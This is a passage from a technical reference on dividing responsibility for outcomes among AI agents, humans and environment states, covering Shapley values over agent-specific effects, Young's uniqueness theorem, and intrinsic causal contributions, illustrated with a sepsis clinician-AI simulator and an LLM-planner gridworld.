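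$$L_1 = \underbrace{(L_1 - L_2)}_{\text{infrastructure}} + \underbrace{(L_2 - L_3)}_{\text{policy}} + \underbrace{L_3}_{\text{residual}}.$$

The Shapley value then divides the infrastructure part among individual messages. The identity must hold because the intermediate terms cancel, and it did hold on all 3,852 episodes that Sharma checked.

The formula repairs the faults first and then replaces the policy, but one could equally replace the policy first, while the faults are still present. The policy-first columns were calculated for this report from Sharma's results. This is possible because those results include the reference policy, whose mean loss of $31.37 contains no infrastructure effect.

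| Policy | Mean loss | Infrastructure, faults first | Policy, faults first | Infrastructure, policy first | Policy, policy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | $166.60 | −6.8% | 88.0% | 0% | 81.2% |
| Rule-based | $213.63 | 75.1% | 10.2% | 0% | 85.3% |
| ReAct | $134.15 | 59.3% | 17.3% | 0% | 76.6% |

The remainder in each row is the residual, which is the same in both orders. The optimistic policy ships goods at the first sign of payment, and its infrastructure effect is negative because a missing message sometimes stops it from shipping too early. Sharma attributes 75.1% of the rule-based policy's loss to the environment, but the figure is zero in the other order. This policy would have lost little without faults, but the faults would have caused no loss on average under a better policy.

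Sharma also tested attribution methods on 545 episodes with known causes. Faults caused the loss in 365 of them and the agent caused it in 180. A method that could intervene only on the agent's steps attributed to the agent all $114,383.40 of the loss that faults had caused. Methods that could also repair messages divided the loss between agent and infrastructure without error. This is good evidence that an analysis should include every route by which a loss can arise, since the loss from an omitted route is attributed to the remaining ones. The test doesn't support the order, though, because the faults were the cause by construction. Sharma built the fault episodes by taking cases that the policy handled cleanly and adding faults until a loss appeared.

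In one case, Sharma gives a reason for choosing one order over another. A settlement message was dropped, the ReAct agent kept checking the processor and then escalated the case, and the merchant ended up $28 worse off. Either repairing the faults or shipping the goods at the start would have prevented the loss. Sharma attributes it to the infrastructure, arguing that the agent had no evidence at the start that the money had arrived. This argument about what the agent could know has some force for this decision. It is weaker for the policies as a whole, because the reference policy had no privileged information either and, on average, lost no more with the faults than without them.

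## Dividing the agents' part with the Shapley value

In the sepsis case, 0.374 of the total effect of 0.82 runs through later actions of the clinician and the AI. To divide that amount between them, an analyst needs to know how much of it would have occurred if only one of them had acted differently.

### The game behind the scores

The agent-specific effect supplies this number for any set of agents. For a set $C$, it is

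$$\mathrm{ASE}^{C} = \mathbb{E}[\,Y_{I(C)} \mid \tau\,] - \tau(Y),$$

where $I(C)$ stands for the interventions in the second pass of the two-pass algorithm.

Triantafyllou and colleagues describe the definition in terms of three worlds. In the first, the studied agent takes the alternative action and everyone responds freely. The second is the recorded run. In the third, the studied agent takes the recorded action, the members of $C$ repeat their actions from the first world, and the other agents repeat theirs from the second. The first world is used only for the actions that the members of $C$ repeat, and the effect is the difference in outcome between the third world and the second.

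Setting $v(C) = \mathrm{ASE}^{C}$ gives a coalition game, which this reference calls the fixed-action game because the members' actions are set in advance and nobody in the third world reacts to anything. The empty coalition is worth 0, because a replay in which nobody changes anything reproduces the record. The agent who took the studied action is also a player, through its later actions. For the override at step 10, for example, the clinician is one of the two agents who share the 0.374.

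In the relay example, the game looks like this:

| Who takes the counterfactual action | Relay sends | Executor does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Executor | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The executor adds 10 whether it joins first or second, and the relay never adds anything. The Shapley value therefore gives the executor 10 and the relay 0, although the executor would not have changed its action without the relay. In the third row, the executor takes action 1 after receiving 0, which it would never do of its own accord.

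For the sepsis patient, Triantafyllou and colleagues report that more of the agents' part goes to the AI than to the clinician. Subtracting the 54.4% that runs through the patient's condition from their figure of 73.5% for the clinician's blame leaves her 19.1% of the total effect. The AI gets 26.5%. Measured as chance of success, her share is about 0.157 and the AI's is about 0.217.

### Why not follow paths instead

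Mediation analysis already had the concept of a path-specific effect, which is the part of an effect that travels along chosen links of the causal graph. The analyst deactivates the other links, so that the variable at the end of a deactivated link behaves as if the action had never changed.

Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that a path-specific effect can fail to measure how an AI's suggestion affects the patient through the clinician. To calculate this effect, one lets the clinician see the alternative suggestion, deactivates the link from the suggestion to the patient, and holds the AI's later suggestions as recorded. This fails for a clinician who ignores the AI and decides by the patient's condition alone. Suppose the recorded treatment left the patient looking stable, so the clinician did nothing, and the patient later died. The alternative would have made the patient visibly worse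 at first, and the clinician would have taken over and given a drug that worked. Her reaction would have saved the patient, but the path-specific effect through her is zero. She doesn't respond to the suggestion itself, and the deactivated link keeps the patient's readings as they were, so she has no reason to step in.

Reactivating that link solves the problem, but the alternative treatment then also acts on the patient directly, and the measure counts this benefit. A clinician who never overrides anything can therefore receive credit for a better drug that the AI chose. In the sepsis simulator, when the clinician accepted every recommendation, the average path-specific effect through her was still positive, while the agent-specific effect was zero. A similar anomaly appeared for the AI when the clinician did not trust it at all.

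Either version also keeps the AI's later suggestions as recorded, so they can't change in response to what the clinician does. This removes the exchange in which the AI responds to her decisions and she responds to its next suggestions.

The three worlds address these problems. The clinician reacts in the first world, where the patient's readings and the AI's suggestions are free to change. The outcome comes from the third world, where the recorded suggestion is back in place, so a clinician who would have done the same thing anyway contributes nothing. A path-specific effect can't reproduce this because it compares only two worlds, so each link either transmits the change or behaves as if there had been none. To connect the two concepts, Triantafyllou and colleagues define a broader one, the fixed path-specific effect, which gives each link one of three settings. Links out of the chosen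 agents' later actions carry values from the first world, and links out of everyone else's later actions carry recorded values. The remaining links work as usual, starting from the recorded action.

The drawback is that actions in the third world may not suit the situation. The clinician who takes over, for example, gives her rescue drug to a patient who looks stable. If the drug works on that patient too, the effect through her is as large as it should be. If it works only after the alternative treatment, the effect through her is zero, and the benefit is counted in the states' part along with the rest of the interaction. The agent-specific effect therefore measures what her changed actions would have achieved without the change that prompted them.

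### Four conditions on a fair division

Triantafyllou and colleagues justify the Shapley value with four axioms, which are conditions that any division of the agents' part should meet. The marginal contribution of agent $j$ to a coalition $S$ that doesn't include it is $\Delta_j(S) = v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$, and the agent's score is $\phi_j$.

- Efficiency: the scores sum to the total agent-specific effect, $\sum_j \phi_j = v(\{1,\dots,n\})$.
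- Invariance: if $\Delta_j(S) = 0$ for every $S$, then $\phi_j = 0$.
- Symmetry: if $\Delta_j(S) = \Delta_k(S)$ for every $S$ that contains neither $j$ nor $k$, then $\phi_j = \phi_k$.
- Contribution monotonicity: if $\Delta_j(S)$ is at least as large in model $M_1$ as in model $M_2$ for every $S$, then $\phi_j$ is at least as large in $M_1$ as in $M_2$.

Each of them excludes some rule that an auditor might find reasonable. In the game from the first section, player 1 is worth 2 alone, player 2 is worth 4 alone and the pair is worth 10.

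| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Axioms it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets its worth alone | 2 | 4 | Efficiency |
| Equal shares of the total | 5 | 5 | Invariance, contribution monotonicity |
| Marginal contribution in a fixed order | 2 | 8 | Symmetry |
| Total split in proportion to worth alone | 3.33 | 6.67 | Contribution monotonicity |
| Shapley value | 4 | 6 | None |

Equal shares would reward an agent who changed nothing. Crediting the agents in a fixed order, such as the AI first because it moves first in each round, can give different credit to players with the same role. For example, if neither player can achieve anything alone and the pair achieves 10, the first player gets 0 and the second gets 10.

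Proportional division fails less visibly. If player 2's worth alone falls from 4 to 1 and the pair's worth falls from 10 to 7, player 1 still adds 2 alone and 6 to player 2, but its proportional score rises from 3.33 to 4.67. This violates contribution monotonicity, because when an agent's marginal contributions are equal in two models, the inequality holds in both directions and the scores must be equal.

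An agent's score therefore depends only on its marginal contributions. It doesn't depend on whether the clinician broke a protocol or could have foreseen the AI's response, so an auditor who wants to assign blame must consider such facts separately.

### Why only the Shapley value remains

Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity. His proof does not assume additivity, which earlier characterisations had usually relied on. Additivity requires that the scores for the sum of two games equal the sum of the scores for each.

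The proof is short for two players. In the example, player 1 adds 2 alone and 6 when it joins player 2. In a second game, where each player is worth 2 alone and the pair is worth 8, both players have these same marginal contributions. By symmetry and efficiency, each gets 4. Player 1 contributes the same in both games, so its score in the original game must also be 4, and by efficiency player 2 gets the remaining 6.

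Pintér (2015), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, extends this copying step to any number of players. His example has three players, each worth nothing alone. The right-hand column gives the only scores that satisfy the axioms.

| Game | Worth of {1,2} | Worth of {1,3} | Worth of {2,3} | Worth of all three | Scores of 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 1.5, 0.5 |
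| Players 1 and 2 made alike | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 |
| All three made alike | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

The argument runs from the bottom row upwards. In the bottom game, all three players are alike, so they get 1 each. Player 3 has the same marginal contributions in the middle game, so it gets 1 there too, and players 1 and 2 share the other 3 equally, getting 1.5 each. Player 2 has the same marginal contributions in the original game as in the middle game, so its original score is also 1.5. Similar arguments that start by copying a different player give the other two scores.

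The version of Young's theorem in Triantafyllou and colleagues adds a fourth axiom, invariance, to Young's three, but it follows from the other three. In a game where every coalition is worth 0, all players are alike and their scores sum to 0, so each gets 0. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as those players, all 0, so contribution monotonicity requires that it also get 0.

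The invariance axiom is redundant, but the theorem still holds. Dropping that axiom would not change the relay's score of zero, because the other three axioms already imply it. Giving the relay some credit would require dropping efficiency, symmetry or contribution monotonicity, or applying the Shapley value to a different game.

### Whether the theorem covers these games

The proof uses games other than the one in question. If a rule only has to work for a restricted class of games, and the proof needs games outside that class, the proof fails and other rules may also satisfy the axioms. Pintér warns that each class needs its own check. For example, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies Shapley's original axioms on monotone games, in which a larger coalition is never worth less, but other rules also satisfy them on strictly monotone games, in which a larger coalition is always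 worth more.

Triantafyllou and colleagues restate Young's theorem for agent-specific effects without separately proving that it carries over. These effects can produce every coalition game, even though they come from a particular kind of causal model. The argument for this, given next, is this reference's own.

Take any game $v$ with $n$ players and $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Let one agent first choose $x$, which is 0 or 1, and let the next state record the choice. All $n$ agents, including the first, then see that state and copy it, so $A_j = x$. The outcome depends only on who did 1:

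$$Y = v(\{\,j : A_j = 1\,\}).$$

Nothing is random. In the recorded run, $x$ is 0, everyone does 0 and $Y = 0$. Had $x$ been 1, everyone would have done 1. To find the effect through a coalition $S$, the analyst resets $x$ to 0, makes the members of $S$ do 1 and keeps everyone else at 0. The outcome is $v(S)$, so $\mathrm{ASE}^S = v(S)$ for every coalition.

Because $v$ was arbitrary, every coalition game can arise from agent-specific effects. Noise monotonicity doesn't exclude any of these models, because a variable without noise satisfies it trivially. Contribution monotonicity prevents a rule from treating two systems differently when they produce the same game, so Young's theorem applies in full. This argument assumes that contribution monotonicity compares any two systems with the same number of agents, each with its own recorded run, rather than only two models of a single run.

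The question would reopen if the purpose were only to divide effects in failed runs where the outcome is success or failure, as in the sepsis experiments. Every coalition's number then lies between 0 and 1. Pintér proves that the axioms single out the Shapley value on any class that contains the games needed for his copying step, but this restricted class doesn't always contain them. Suppose one agent's changes alone would have ensured success, the other's alone would have achieved nothing, and both together would have given a 50% chance. Copying the first agent produces a pair worth 1.5, and copying the second produces a pair worth −0.5, neither of which is between 0 and 1.

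Pintér points out that Young's result holds on some classes of games that fail his condition, so failing it does not mean that other rules become possible. For the pair just described, the scores can still be derived using only games within the range. Raising the second agent's worth alone to 0.5 and the pair's to 1 leaves the first agent's marginal contributions unchanged. The second agent now adds 0.5 alone and nothing to the first. Giving the first agent these same contributions produces a game in which each agent alone and the pair are all worth 0.5. Working back from that game forces scores of 0.75 and −0.25, the Shapley values. This settles only one game with two agents, and establishing uniqueness just for failed runs with a yes-or-no outcome would still require a general proof.

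### Different cases with the same scores

Even where the axioms determine the scores completely, very different situations can have the same scores. Suppose a patient would have survived only if both the clinician and the AI had changed their later actions. Each gets the same score as they would if a change by either alone had been enough.

| Case | Clinician alone | AI alone | Both | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
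| Both must change | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Either can change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Symmetry and efficiency force the equal split in both cases. An investigator would still want to tell the cases apart, because a safeguard that alters only the AI's behaviour would have saved the patient in the second case but not in the first.

The scores for the step-10 override have the same ambiguity. With two agents, the difference between their scores always equals the difference between their separate effects, so the AI's separate effect must exceed the clinician's by about 0.06. Beyond that, the scores leave a wide range open. The AI's changed actions alone might have given the patient a 6% chance of success and the clinician's alone no chance, with nearly all of the 0.374 requiring both. Or the AI's alone might have given 37% and the clinician's alone 31%, with almost complete overlap. Either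 pair of numbers leads to scores of 0.217 and 0.157. (These figures are this reference's own calculations from the published shares.)

An analyst who has computed the scores exactly has also computed the separate effects, so reporting them takes no further computation. With two agents, three numbers describe the whole game, and publishing only the two scores seems a mistake. With ten agents there are over a thousand coalitions, so a summary is unavoidable, but the effect through each agent alone and the loss from leaving each one out would still show most of what is lost in the averages.

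### Scores in the sepsis simulator

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the scores on 600 simulated runs in which treatment failed. They computed the TCFE of every alternative action in these runs and kept the 8,728 with a TCFE of at least 0.8, about 15 per run. They also varied a trust parameter that determines how likely the clinician is to override the AI.

For these actions, as mentioned in the first section, the two agents' separate effects missed their joint effect by up to 95%. The Shapley value splits this gap equally between the agents. If the 95% is relative to the joint effect, each agent's score differs from its separate effect by at most almost half of the joint effect. The paper also notes that the Shapley scores always summed to the joint effect, but the formula guarantees this even when its input estimates are wrong.

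As trust rose, the clinician's average share fell and the AI's rose. At full trust, the clinician's share was zero and the AI received all of the agents' part. This held whether the studied action was the clinician's or the AI's, and it matched the trend Triantafyllou and colleagues had found earlier for the separate effects. They conclude that the Shapley value divides the agents' part completely while keeping what made agent-specific effects useful.

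This check is sensible but not demanding. The clinician's score at full trust is guaranteed to be zero, since she never overrides the AI. At lower levels of trust, the trend goes in the direction one would expect when she chooses more of the treatments herself. With two agents, the Shapley value also can't rank them differently from their separate effects, since it adds the same amount to both. It can in larger groups, as in Pintér's example, where three players are each worth nothing alone but receive three different scores. A test with three or more agents whose actions interact would therefore show more about what the averaging contributes.

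The experiments tell us more about the size of the effects. In the earlier paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues applied the same threshold to 9,197 alternative actions. Even at a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone. In many of these cases, it would therefore have been easy to mistakenly blame the AI for the clinician's response. But the 40% doesn't apply to AI recommendations in general, because these actions came from failed runs that a single different choice would very probably have saved. The clinician was also a trained policy with random overrides, not a person.

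### The cost of exact scores

Computing the Shapley value exactly requires the effect through every non-empty coalition of agents. With $n$ agents there are $2^n - 1$ coalitions, which is 3 for two agents, 63 for six, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. Estimating each effect requires many noise samples. Triantafyllou and colleagues consider this manageable for the small groups they have in mind, such as a clinician with an AI assistant.

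Slow agents make the computation take even longer. In the gridworld, the language model accounts for more than 90% of the sampling time, and the actors' neural networks for roughly the rest. Triantafyllou and colleagues infer that the method would scale much better with a less capable but faster model.

The fixed-action game can also be computed with less work, in a way they don't discuss. The agents have to make decisions only in the first world. Every later action in the third world is either recorded or already stored, so the analyst can query the language model once per noise sample and reuse its answers for all coalitions. She then has to repeat only the environment simulation for each coalition, which takes hardly any time in the gridworld. She can also drop any agent whose stored actions match the record in every sample, because such an agent adds nothing to any coalition. Dropping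 an agent halves the number of coalitions.

For larger groups, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest a sampling method that Jia and colleagues published in 2019 for valuing training data. The number of coalitions it evaluates grows in proportion to $n(\log n)^2$ instead of $2^n$, and its scores still sum to the total. The effects must be bounded, as they are in both the gridworld and the sepsis simulator.

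In a simpler kind of sampling, the analyst draws random orders of arrival, records what each agent adds in each order, and averages each agent's contributions. With twenty agents, 1,000 orders require at most 20,000 coalition evaluations. The averages sum exactly to the worth of the full group, as they do over all orders, and a null player still gets exactly zero. Symmetry holds only approximately, because two interchangeable agents will usually receive slightly different scores by chance. For a yes-or-no outcome in a failed run, each marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, so 1,000 orders give each score a standard error of at most about 0.03, not counting any error in the coalition values themselves. The exact sum can't be used to check for sampling error, because the chance errors in the agents' scores cancel out in the total.

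## Dividing the states' part by explained variance

For the override at step 10, 0.446 of the total effect runs through the patient's condition over several steps, and an investigator may want to know which steps mattered. Triantafyllou and colleagues base each state's score on how much uncertainty about the effect would disappear if one knew the randomness that entered at that step. They don't treat states as players in a second coalition game, because a coalition of states might put the patient's step-12 readings from one run directly after the step-11 readings from another, a sequence that no patient's body would produce. Agents don't raise this problem, since they can repeat stored actions whatever the others do. The method intervenes only on actions and leaves the environment's mechanisms intact.

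### Intrinsic causal contributions

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2024) defines the underlying measure, intrinsic causal contribution (ICC). A variable's ICC to a target is how much knowing the variable's own noise term reduces uncertainty about the target. It excludes what the variable inherits from its causes.

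PyWhy's *Quantifying Intrinsic Causal Influence*, a guide to the DoWhy software library, introduces the idea with three trains. Suppose train B waits for train A, train C waits for train B, and each adds a random delay of its own. For illustration, let the variances of these added delays be 80 for A, 15 for B and 5 for C, so that C's total delay has a variance of 100. Knowing B's total delay makes C's delay much easier to predict, because it removes 95 of the 100. But most of the variance in B's delay comes from A, so B's intrinsic contribution is only 15, compared with 80 for A and 5 for C.

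For the general definition, let $T$ be a set of variables whose noise terms $U_T$ one already knows. With variance as the measure of uncertainty, the contribution of a variable $X_j$ to a target $Y$ is

$$\mathrm{ICC}(X_j \to Y \mid T) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid U_T)] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid U_T, U_j)].$$

The first term is the variance that remains, on average, when one knows the noise in $T$. The second is what remains when one also knows $U_j$.

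Janzing and colleagues use structure-preserving interventions to give a reduction in uncertainty a causal meaning as well as a predictive one. An ordinary intervention might make train B ten minutes late whatever happened to train A. In a structure-preserving intervention, we observe when A arrived, draw B's additional delay at random from its usual distribution, and apply the result. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* that this leaves the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged. B's additional delay is a noise term with no causes within the model, so it works like a randomised treatment, and any association between it and C's lateness reflects B's influence on C.

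### The score of a state

The target here is not the outcome itself but the difference in outcome, under the same noise, between the two replays that the r-SSE compares (the recorded action with the counterfactual later ones, and the full counterfactual run):

$$\Delta Y = Y_I - Y_{a_{i,t}},$$

whose expected value, given the record, is the r-SSE. It varies because the record leaves some of the noise undetermined.

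Let $V_k$ be the variance of $\Delta Y$ that remains, on average, when one knows all the noise from before step $k$:

$$V_k = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\Delta Y \mid \tau, \mathbf{U}^{<S_k}) \mid \tau\bigr].$$

Learning the noise of step $k$ as well reduces this to $V_{k+1}$, so the ICC of the state $S_k$ is $V_k - V_{k+1}$. Triantafyllou and colleagues turn it into a score by taking its share of the total variance and multiplying by the r-SSE:

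$$\psi_{S_k} = \frac{V_k - V_{k+1}}{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta Y \mid \tau)} \cdot \text{r-SSE}.$$

This rule is called r-SSE-ICC. If the total variance is zero, every state's score is zero. The r-SSE enters the TCFE with a minus sign, so a state's contribution to the TCFE is $-\psi_{S_k}$.

The rule takes its total from a mean but its proportions from a variance. Using means for the proportions too would give every state a score of zero in this formula. Learning a noise term may raise or lower the expected value of $\Delta Y$, but these changes average to zero over all the values one might learn.

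For the override at step 10, Triantafyllou and colleagues report that knowing the patient's counterfactual state at step 13 would remove almost all uncertainty about the r-SSE, while knowing any earlier state would help much less. Step 13 therefore gets by far the largest share of the 0.446. But the vasopressors need not have taken effect at step 13. If they would have stabilised the patient at step 11 in every replay, that benefit would add nothing to the variance, so step 11 would get no credit for it.

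### Why the states have a fixed order

When noise terms interact, their contributions depend on the order in which one learns them. Suppose two later states each involve a fair coin toss, and $\Delta Y$ is −1 if the tosses match and 0 if they don't. The r-SSE is −0.5. Learning the first toss leaves the uncertainty about $\Delta Y$ unchanged, because the second still matches it with probability one half. Learning the second then removes all the uncertainty. In time order, the first state therefore gets 0 and the second gets −0.5, although both tosses affect $\Delta Y$ in the same way.

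Janzing and colleagues' main version of ICC avoids this by taking the Shapley average over all orders, which would give each state −0.25. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the "plain" version, with a single order. Their reason is that states, unlike agents, have a unique causal order, the order of time, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one arbitrarily.

That is true if one considers only causal orders. But the Shapley average also includes orders in which one learns later noise before earlier noise, so leaving those out still affects the scores. I think *Graph-based causal variance decompositions* (Saarela and Karvanen, 2026) offers a better defence, which is that the order is part of the question. In its hospital example, the variables are a patient's social group, clinical condition and hospital, and the outcome is whether the patient receives timely treatment. Putting clinical condition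 before social group measures differences between groups among patients in the same condition. The opposite order includes differences that arise because the groups differ in condition. For a recorded run, time order measures how much uncertainty each step would have resolved as events unfolded.

Dividing the variance in time order is sensible, but it gives up the symmetry that Triantafyllou and colleagues require for agents. The later of two states gets all the uncertainty that they create only in combination. However, time order takes far less computation. With 20 states, it needs the remaining variance for 21 sets of noise terms, whereas a Shapley average needs it for about a million.

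### When the scores sum to the r-SSE

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the scores of the states after the studied action sum to the r-SSE if the variance of $\Delta Y$ is positive. Let the action occur at step $t$ and the outcome at step $t_Y$. Adding up the ICCs, every term except the first and last cancels:

$$\sum_{k=t+1}^{t_Y} (V_k - V_{k+1}) = V_{t+1} - V_{t_Y+1}.$$

The last term is zero because, given all the noise up to the outcome, the equations determine both replays exactly. The first term equals the full variance, $\mathrm{Var}(\Delta Y \mid \tau)$. Any noise values that fit the record make both replays match it until the studied action, so noise before the action cannot affect $\Delta Y$. That noise also carries no information about later noise, since the noise terms are independent. The ICCs therefore sum to the full variance, and multiplying each ICC's share of that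 variance by the r-SSE gives scores that sum to the r-SSE.

This result requires the noise at different steps to be independent. If a patient's frailty affected the noise at every step, learning the early noise could reveal something about the later noise, and $V_{t+1}$ would be smaller than the full variance. The scores of the later states would then not add up to the whole r-SSE.

The condition of positive variance can also fail, although Triantafyllou and colleagues call it relatively mild. The relay example has an r-SSE of −10 and no noise, so every state scores zero and the whole −10 remains undivided. The same happens if an alternative treatment would certainly have saved the patient and the agents' changed reactions alone would certainly not have. The r-SSE is then −1, its largest possible magnitude, but the rule does not help the investigator locate it among the states.

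Even slight noise changes this. Suppose the operator's direct contribution of 4 in the relay example varied by 0.01 in either direction, depending on a random event late in the run. The state in which that event occurred would be assigned the entire −10. An analyst who sees only zeros should therefore check the r-SSE before concluding that the states didn't matter. If a single state has a large score, the analyst should check how much variance there was to divide.

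### The four penalty cells

The gridworld has little randomness, so a reader can check the scores by hand. In the counterfactual run, the actor carries a green object across four green cells at steps 11 to 14. Triantafyllou and colleagues report that only these four states have nonzero scores and that the scores fall from the first to the last.

The following calculation is this reference's own reconstruction from the paper's reward table and recorded run. It covers only the random penalties and does not discount later ones. The penalty for a green cell is 50, 40 or 30 with a pink object, and 15, 10 or 5 with a green object. Under noise monotonicity, the same noise gives the worst, middle or mildest penalty in both replays, so $\Delta Y$ changes by −35, −30 or −25 at each green cell. At every step except step 11, the recorded penalty of −25 rules out the mildest result.

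| Step | Probabilities of −35, −30 and −25 | Mean difference | Variance | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | −30 | 7.5 | 36.7% | −48.2 |
| 12 | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | −33 | 6 | 29.4% | −38.5 |
| 13 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | −33.75 | 4.69 | 22.9% | −30.1 |
| 14 | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | −34.5 | 2.25 | 11.0% | −14.4 |
| Total | | −131.25 | 20.44 | 100% | −131.25 |

The penalties at different cells are independent, so their variances add and the order makes no difference. The scores fall, as in the paper, but the mean loss per cell rises. The last cell has the largest expected loss but gets the smallest score, because its loss is almost certain. The first cell's score of −48.2 is larger than any loss the cell can cause, since the worst possible difference there is −35.

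In this case the mean differences would themselves be a natural set of scores, because the total reward is a sum over steps. They sum to the r-SSE, and each shows how much the wrong object would have reduced the reward at that cell. A patient's survival is a single result at the end, not a sum over steps, so something like ICC is needed much more there.

Delivery makes the mismatch worse. An object earns its value only at the location of its own colour, so at the green location a green object earns 150 and a pink one earns nothing. Including delivery adds a guaranteed loss of 150 to the r-SSE. The state in which delivery occurs has no uncertainty and still scores zero. The extra 150 goes to the four penalty cells in the same proportions as before, which brings the first cell's score to −103.

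The scores fall along the route only because the actor's bad luck in the recorded run makes the last three penalties easier to predict. Without the information from the recorded penalties, the four variances would be 7.5, 10, 12.5 and 15, and the scores would rise. Triantafyllou and colleagues explain the falling scores by greater uncertainty about the earlier penalties and write that the penalty distributions confirm this, but on the distributions alone, the later penalties are more uncertain.

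The ranking therefore depends on the assumption that bad luck carries over from pink cells to green ones. Under the independent noise that Li and colleagues assume, the record gives no information about these cells, and the penalties in the two replays are also independent of each other. The variances become 37.5, 50, 62.5 and 75, and the shares rise from 17% for the first cell to 33% for the last, so an auditor would name the last cell as the most important instead of the first.

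ICCs don't always depend on the model in this way. Saarela and Karvanen note that, for an ordinary outcome with no hidden common causes, contributions in causal order match a decomposition computed directly from observed data. But no data set contains $\Delta Y$, because it is a difference between two runs that never took place.

### One sign for every state

Knowing more of the noise never increases the expected remaining variance, so no ICC is negative and every nonzero score has the same sign as the r-SSE. The rule therefore cannot show that one state helped while another did harm. Suppose that undoing the action's influence would gain either 0 or 20 at one state, with equal probability, and would certainly lose 30 at the next. The r-SSE is 10 − 30 = −20. All the uncertainty comes from the first state, so it scores −20 even though its expected contribution is a gain of 10. The second state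 causes the entire loss but scores 0.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also count the noise of every action taken in state $S_k$ as part of that state's noise. If the patient's body were completely predictable and the only uncertainty were whether the clinician would override the AI at step 11, the state at step 11 would receive the whole r-SSE. This would reflect the clinician's unpredictability, but a reader would naturally take it as a fact about the patient.

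Saarela and Karvanen also combine variables, but theirs have no causal order among themselves and play a similar role. A state comes before the actions taken in it, so an analyst could treat the two separately. She would first add the noise of the patient's readings and then the noise of the treatment decisions, estimating one more variance per step. The terms would still cancel in the proof, and the scores would still sum to the r-SSE. I see no good reason to merge them when the purpose is to separate the agents from the environment.

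### Estimating the scores

To estimate $V_k$, the algorithm uses two nested loops. The outer loop draws values for the noise before step $k$ from those that fit the record. The inner loop keeps these values fixed and repeatedly draws the remaining noise. For each complete set of noise values, the algorithm makes the same two passes as for the total agent-specific effect and computes the difference between their outcomes. The variance of these differences within an inner loop is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier noise is fixed, and averaging it over the outer loop gives the estimate of $V_k$.

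The algorithm estimates each variance by dividing by the number of inner draws, whereas an unbiased estimate would divide by one less. With 20 inner draws, it would underestimate each variance by 5% on average. This factor cancels out of the shares if the analyst estimates the total variance the same way. Random errors do not cancel, so when the analyst uses separate draws for $V_k$ and $V_{k+1}$, a state that contributes nothing can get a small positive or negative score.

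Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the rule on the same failed sepsis runs they had used for the agents' scores. They kept alternative actions taken between 4 and 10 rounds before the end of a run, with an r-SSE of at least 0.1 in absolute value and a variance of at least 0.01. This left 437 of the 8,728 actions, or 5%. For each action, they measured how unequal the later states' scores were using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the scores are equal and approaches 1 when one state out of many has the entire total. With four states it can't exceed 0.75, so values for short and long runs are not directly comparable.

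For most of these actions, a few states had nearly all of the score, however many rounds remained. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that estimating the r-SSE accurately requires inferring only a few key counterfactual states. I find this plausible for the actions they kept, and it would help someone decide which parts of a patient's record to examine closely. But their thresholds exclude every effect with little or no variance, so we can't tell from this result how often the rule would leave a large effect undivided. Some of the concentration may also come from the time order, which gives joint uncertainty to the later state. A key state could also be one where the clinician's decision was hard to predict, because the noise of a state includes the actions taken in it.

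The concentration also appeared when they repeated the analysis with five other sets of orderings for noise monotonicity. They say the agreement was clearest for the split between agents and states, which suggests that the state scores varied somewhat more. Similar Gini coefficients would not show that the same states received the high scores, since reversing the four shares in the gridworld, for example, would leave the coefficient unchanged.

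### Longer runs

The number of times the algorithm must be executed to score every state grows in proportion to the length of the recorded run. This is manageable for the few dozen steps in the experiments, but each execution involves many replays in which the agents have to act again. For longer records, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest grouping consecutive states. Scoring blocks of ten steps takes about a tenth of the work, and a block's score is the sum of the scores its states would have received individually.

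If a single state accounts for nearly all the variance, a binary search can find it. The analyst estimates the remaining variance halfway through the run. If it is still close to the total, the state lies in the second half, and if it is close to zero, the state lies in the first. She then repeats this within that half, and so on. For 1,000 steps, this takes about ten runs of the algorithm instead of about 1,000. The search works because the remaining variance can only fall as she learns more of the noise. It ends with estimates just before and just after one state, and their difference gives that state's share. If the share is well below 100%, other states contribute too, and she has to search the stretches on either side.

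## Why an influential agent can score zero

In the sepsis case, the clinician and the AI each received part of the agents' share of the effect. In the gridworld, two of the three agents received none of the agents' share, although one of the two had changed its instructions and another agent had followed them.

### A planner and two actors

The gridworld agents are a planner and two actors. The planner is a Llama 2 language model prompted with a few examples. It gives each actor one instruction at a time: examine a box, pick up an object of a certain colour, or go to a delivery location. The actors are neural networks trained to carry out these instructions. A separate component, the reporter, gives the planner a text description of what the boxes contain and what each actor is carrying.

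In the recorded run, actor 1's box holds a pink and a yellow object, and actor 2's box holds a pink and a green one. Delivery earns 180 for a pink object, 150 for a green one and 90 for a yellow one. At step 2, the planner tells both actors to pick up the pink objects, and at step 4 it sends them to the pink delivery location. Both deliver, and the total reward is 183.2 after penalties.

Triantafyllou and colleagues then make actor 2 disobey and pick up the green object. When the planner learns of this, it sends actor 2 to the green location instead. Actor 2 takes a different route and arrives two steps earlier. Actor 1 receives the same instructions as before and makes the same moves.

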